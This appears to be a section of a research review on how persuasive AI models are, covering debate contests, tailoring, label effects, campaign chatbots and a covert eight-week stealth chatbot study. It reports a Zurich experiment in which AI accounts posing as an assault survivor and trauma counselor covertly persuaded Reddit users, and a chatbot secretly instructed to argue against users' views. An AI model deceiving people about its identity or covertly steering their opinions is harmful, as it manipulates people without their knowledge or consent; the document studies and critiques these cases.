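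Models can also adapt to what someone has written when they have no profile of that person. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models answer posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Crowdworkers compared these answers with human comments that had changed the poster's view. In 83% of cases, they thought the model's answer was more likely to change it.

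The original posters never saw the models' answers, so the 83% is based on outsiders' predictions of how the posters would react. It may partly reflect the models' politeness. A classifier found language expressing trust in nearly all of the models' answers, often in an opening like the one in the paper's title, but seldom in the successful human comments.

Hölbling and colleagues, by contrast, count a conversation as personalized only if the model received information about the person, so they classify the quiz as not personalized, even though Claude could respond to everything a quiz taker wrote. These differences make summaries easy to misread. For example, Moore and colleagues correctly write that personalized models are more persuasive, citing the 2025 British experiments, but the gain in those experiments was less than half a point.

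### How much tailoring could explain

Models outperformed human persuaders in the quiz and the 2026 contests, apparently without profiles of the people they were persuading, so personal information can't fully explain their lead. In the British experiments, the estimated benefit of such information was 0.4% of the scale. The debate results don't rule out a gain that small, so they are compatible with the British estimate, which is far more precise.

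The 2026 contests also provide some evidence on whether persuaders need to know who they are arguing with. Hackenburg and colleagues divided persuadees into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and psychology. In 45 of the groups, AI had a significant lead over human persuaders, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two of the 14 characteristics they tested clearly changed the size of the lead, and both concerned the issue itself. AI's lead was larger among people who disagreed more at the start and among those who knew less about the issue.

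A persuader that works on nearly everyone gains less by sorting people into groups. Still, similar average leads across groups don't prove that everyone responded to the same arguments. The models could have chosen different facts for different people as the conversations went on, which wouldn't show up in an analysis by group.

### Whether models win by writing more

Volume fits most of the live experiments. In the quiz and the 2026 contests, the models wrote about five times as much as the people did. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes another case, in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and made more arguments. (The people were better at asking questions.)

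Greater length doesn't explain the models' results in the debates, where GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents, or in the charity appeals, where GPT-4.5 raised more money than the academics with slightly shorter posts.

The skill of the human persuaders may explain part of this. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it tied with coached elite debaters, who were about 5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. So a model would probably still beat an ordinary crowdworker even if it wrote no more than a person. Models would then beat experts by writing more, while wider knowledge or clearer writing might be enough to beat people with no training.

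Another possibility is that persuasion depends more on the number of fact-checkable claims than on the number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both in the same analysis, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. GPT-4 relied more on facts and logic than its opponents did, so it may have made more claims in fewer words. Researchers could check this by counting the claims in the debates, which are public.

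But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the results even in the 2026 contests. Coaching led the elite debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than they were. Slowing the AI had reduced its persuasive effect by roughly 2.6 points each time its claims halved. At that rate, making 12 claims to the debaters' 4.6 should have given it a lead of between 3 and 4 points. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or explaining them better.

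Two other results make it harder to generalize about what models should write to persuade people. Schoenegger and colleagues suspected that words of total certainty, such as "absolutely", helped Claude succeed in the quiz, but in the 2026 contests AI used fewer of these words than people did and still won. Chen and colleagues' results also contrast with the earlier finding that models are more persuasive when told to supply information.

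### Whether people resist AI less

People may also resist less when they argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue against each participant's initial view.

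Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its opinions as fixed in advance. Someone who doesn't argue back also doesn't come up with new reasons for their original view.

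The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a message they could not reply to. Tomaino describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much of a model's lead they could explain.

They probably account for little of GPT-4's lead in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told every participant to be as persuasive as possible, one of the conditions that weakened the effect for Tomaino and Jung, and required everyone to write a rebuttal. Adjusting for whether people thought they had faced an AI also only slightly reduced GPT-4's lead when it tailored its arguments.

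*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no such advantage. In that study, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model presented as either an AI tool or a human expert, and the model reduced belief by similar amounts under both labels. However, people may see a human expert as about as hard to persuade as a machine, whereas Tomaino and Jung's participants thought they were talking to someone like themselves.

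*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* measured resistance more directly. Participants found the chatbot more threatening to their freedom when it had an AI label (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations) and considered it less neutral (0.52). They also argued back slightly more against the AI, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.06). People may defend a conspiracy belief for different reasons than they defend a preference about exercise, so this result and Tomaino's could both be right.

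How much people resist a model's arguments does seem to depend on what they believe about the model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. When the researchers first warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, those people pushed back more, and its persuasive effect fell by 28%.

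In the 2026 contests, nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human, but they may have guessed from the speed and length of the replies. Slowing the AI raised their ratings of how human it seemed by 7.5 points out of 100. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, part of the persuasiveness the AI lost under human limits could be due to stronger resistance rather than fewer facts. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related possibility, that long, rapid messages leave people less chance to evaluate claims and argue back. They reason that opinions formed that way should fade faster, but after several months AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders had. Telling persuadees truthfully who they were talking to, and varying the speed and length of the AI's messages separately, would help distinguish the two explanations.

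## Whether the results hold outside paid studies

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Their AI accounts replied to people on Reddit's r/changemyview forum who had invited challenges to their opinions. This is the field study most similar to the GPT-4 debates, because it included tailored arguments, generic arguments and a human benchmark.

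### The Reddit experiment

The researchers describe their methods and early results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For tailored replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

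For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a model acting as judge chose the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content before it was posted.

The researchers measured persuasion by the forum's own "deltas", which posters award to comments that make them reconsider or modify their view. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

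| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Generic replies beat the human baseline by 14 percentage points, and tailoring replies to inferred attributes added 1.2 points. If the three AI groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for that added effect runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. Tailoring could therefore have helped a fair amount or done harm, but it was not the main reason the AI accounts beat the human baseline.

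The comparison with people is less rigorous than the comparison between kinds of AI reply, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human commenters. The human baseline covers ordinary direct replies, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. But careless commenters can't explain the AI's whole lead. The researchers also compared their AI accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic AI replies had a higher success rate than 98.7% of these users and 96.5% of the experts among them, who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

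Discarding more than half of the posts could have distorted the rates, but probably not enough to change the comparison with humans. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas over the whole experiment. Dividing the 137 deltas by all 1,061 posts gives about 13%, still nearly five times the human baseline.

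The false identities are a bigger problem. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts claimed to be, among others, a survivor of sexual assault, a counselor who treats trauma and a Black critic of Black Lives Matter. An invented life story may persuade people who would reject the same argument from a stranger without that experience. The abstract doesn't give separate success rates for replies with and without these stories, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from lying. Linch considers the dishonesty realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too. That realism is a good reason to take the result seriously as a warning, but the lying makes the experiment less useful for comparing how well AI and people argue.

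The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that Reddit, the forum's moderators and its users had not known about it or given permission. Reddit threatened to sue after the experiment became public in April 2025, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The team abandoned the study without formally publishing it.

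Only a short document remains, which the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running. It has no transcripts, regression tables or group sizes. It is reasonable evidence that AI did much better than the average commenter on this forum, but not of how much better, and it can't settle whether tailoring helps.

### Working out who the reader is

Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the attributes that debaters had reported in a survey. A persuader on social media usually has to guess them. The Zurich researchers do not report how often their model guessed correctly, so the 1.2-point gain is hard to interpret. Correct attributes may add little, or many of the guesses may have been wrong.

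Errors add up quickly across a profile. If a model is right about each of five attributes 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, all five are right for 59% of people:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

At 80% accuracy per attribute, only 33% of profiles are entirely correct. A message tailored to the wrong reader can be less persuasive than a generic one, so a careful persuader might use only the attributes it can infer with confidence. Someone who posts about their grandchildren and their local council reveals their age and location, but perhaps not their political party. Many people post too little for a model to infer much.

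Campaigns can avoid some of this guesswork by looking up registered voters in voter databases, and companies whose chatbots people use every day can draw on months of conversations, but both still need the person to pay attention.

### Getting people to talk

Posters on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, which most people never do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to start such a conversation. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. The first cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The researchers then offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 102 wrote at least one message and 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two.

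Chen and colleagues used these figures to estimate the cost of winning one vote, dividing the cost of each contact by its assumed effect. For chatbots, they assumed 5 percentage points, the effect that remained about a month after a conversation in one of their survey experiments. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case as the chatbot had a similar effect in that experiment, but participants had to watch it. Because people at home may ignore an advertisement, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive on YouTube. They used the lowest answer, 1%. The last row of the table uses the median answer, 14%.

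| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid Prolific workers | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, 1% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, 14% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the range of costs in the first four rows as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. But the chatbots' price advantage depends on the 1% assumption. With the median answer, advertisements cost about a seventh as much per vote as the cheapest chatbot method. The chatbot figures also assume that conversations on Meta would be as persuasive as those in the survey experiment, although Chen and colleagues found Prolific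 workers more willing to engage than Meta users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and say that these may overstate how effective chatbots are.

Scale is another limit. The researchers estimate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages, and about 57,000 votes.

*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections also texted voters using bots taught to sound like the candidate. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns do this, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat.

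Only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to the campaign's report to CBS, cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Out of 100,000 targeted voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. An hour is a demanding standard, though, because the median conversation with canvassers, debaters and AI in the 2026 contests lasted 14 minutes. If everybody who replied moved by the 5 points that Chen and colleagues assume, the campaign would gain 85 votes per 100,000 targeted voters, which could matter in a very close race.

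### When the chatbot already has an audience

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company with a popular chatbot could quietly change its existing users' opinions. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They also asked people who already used AI for a "handoff document" in which their usual chatbot described their preferences. This could give the new chatbot more personal information at the start than a short survey would.

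The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% CI 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal, the stealth chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

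Velez and colleagues stress that opportunities to persuade are rare. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40% of the stealth group never encountered basic income.

Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap, however. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of receiving the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on people who received it because of their group was therefore about twice the overall effect:

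0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The stealth arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. They also had more time to wear off, since the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a stealth argument. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14. The researchers caution that this group was not random, but the higher figure fits the steep decline Hackenburg and colleagues found over ten months.

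A company could argue more often or more forcefully, but it would risk annoying its users. People in the stealth group were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. But their use of the chatbot did not detectably fall during the eight weeks.

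This experiment is closer to ordinary life than a survey, but the researchers still paid people to have ten conversations a week. They also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily. Both choices probably made stealth persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade.

Chatbots have even fewer openings to persuade people on most political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the researchers' platform and immigration in 0.3%. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Those are small shares of a very large number of conversations, and someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has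 invited it to persuade them.

### Is AI persuasion already changing politics?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, somebody should have noticed by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls had also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas one would expect them to have overestimated Democrats if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign.

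Foreign influence operations also look ineffective. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, explains that persuading someone who is listening is the easy part, while getting their attention is hard and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Linch is less certain about the real world but leans the same way, giving more weight to the apparent lack of effects there than to the experiments. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly enough to include marketing, negotiation and relationship-building.

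The election results seem weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. Most of the spending went on advertisements, which cannot answer a viewer's objections, so their failure is little evidence about conversations. Many other things also affect elections and polls, and the effects chatbots could plausibly have had were too small to see. A gain of 85 votes per 100,000 voters is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and Velez and colleagues needed a randomized experiment with more than 2,500 people still taking part at the end to detect the effect of their stealth chatbot. They point out that even an effect of that size could matter in a close election.

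The influence operations are also weak evidence, because OpenAI can only report on those it catches, and its first report dates from 2024, when models were less persuasive. Covert persuasion can also work without being noticed. The Zurich researchers say that no user of r/changemyview voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments posted from the researchers' accounts, although the experiment ran for four months on a forum whose users like to challenge arguments.

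Linch adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Experiments lag behind the newest models, and ethical limits keep researchers from testing everything a manipulator might try. As an example, Linch compares the Reddit accounts, which did better than about 98% of users, with an OpenAI test in which paid raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, whereas the Reddit result was based on deltas awarded by posters. The Reddit system also invented identities and chose among 16 drafts.

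There is little sign that chatbots have swung an election by several points, and an effect that large would probably have left evidence. Smaller effects are much harder to rule out. Campaigns that text voters could test for them by randomly choosing which voters hear from a chatbot and then comparing turnout and opinions between the two groups, as political scientists have long done with canvassing.

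### Labels

Several experiments suggest that requiring AI to identify itself does little to protect people from persuasion once they are reading its arguments. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, introducing itself at random as either an AI or a human. Both versions moved opinion by the same amount, about 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The 95% interval around the difference extends about 0.06 points in each direction, so the label is unlikely to have changed the effect by more than a fifth. Some participants may have doubted that the "human" was real, which would have hidden part of any difference.

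*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published by Tech Policy Press, likewise found little evidence that ChatGPT's persuasiveness depended on people's view of AI as a source. The researchers had considered that people might trust AI because it seems objective, in which case its influence could fade as attitudes toward AI change. Tomaino found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

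An AI label may matter more before the conversation starts. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and the United Kingdom viewed AI outreach negatively when they judged hypothetical campaign contacts that disclosed both the use of AI and the intention to persuade. The researchers suggest that this could limit such campaigns' reach and reduce trust in them. However, participants were judging descriptions, and people who disapprove of campaign chatbots in principle may still reply when one texts them about an issue such as their electricity bill.
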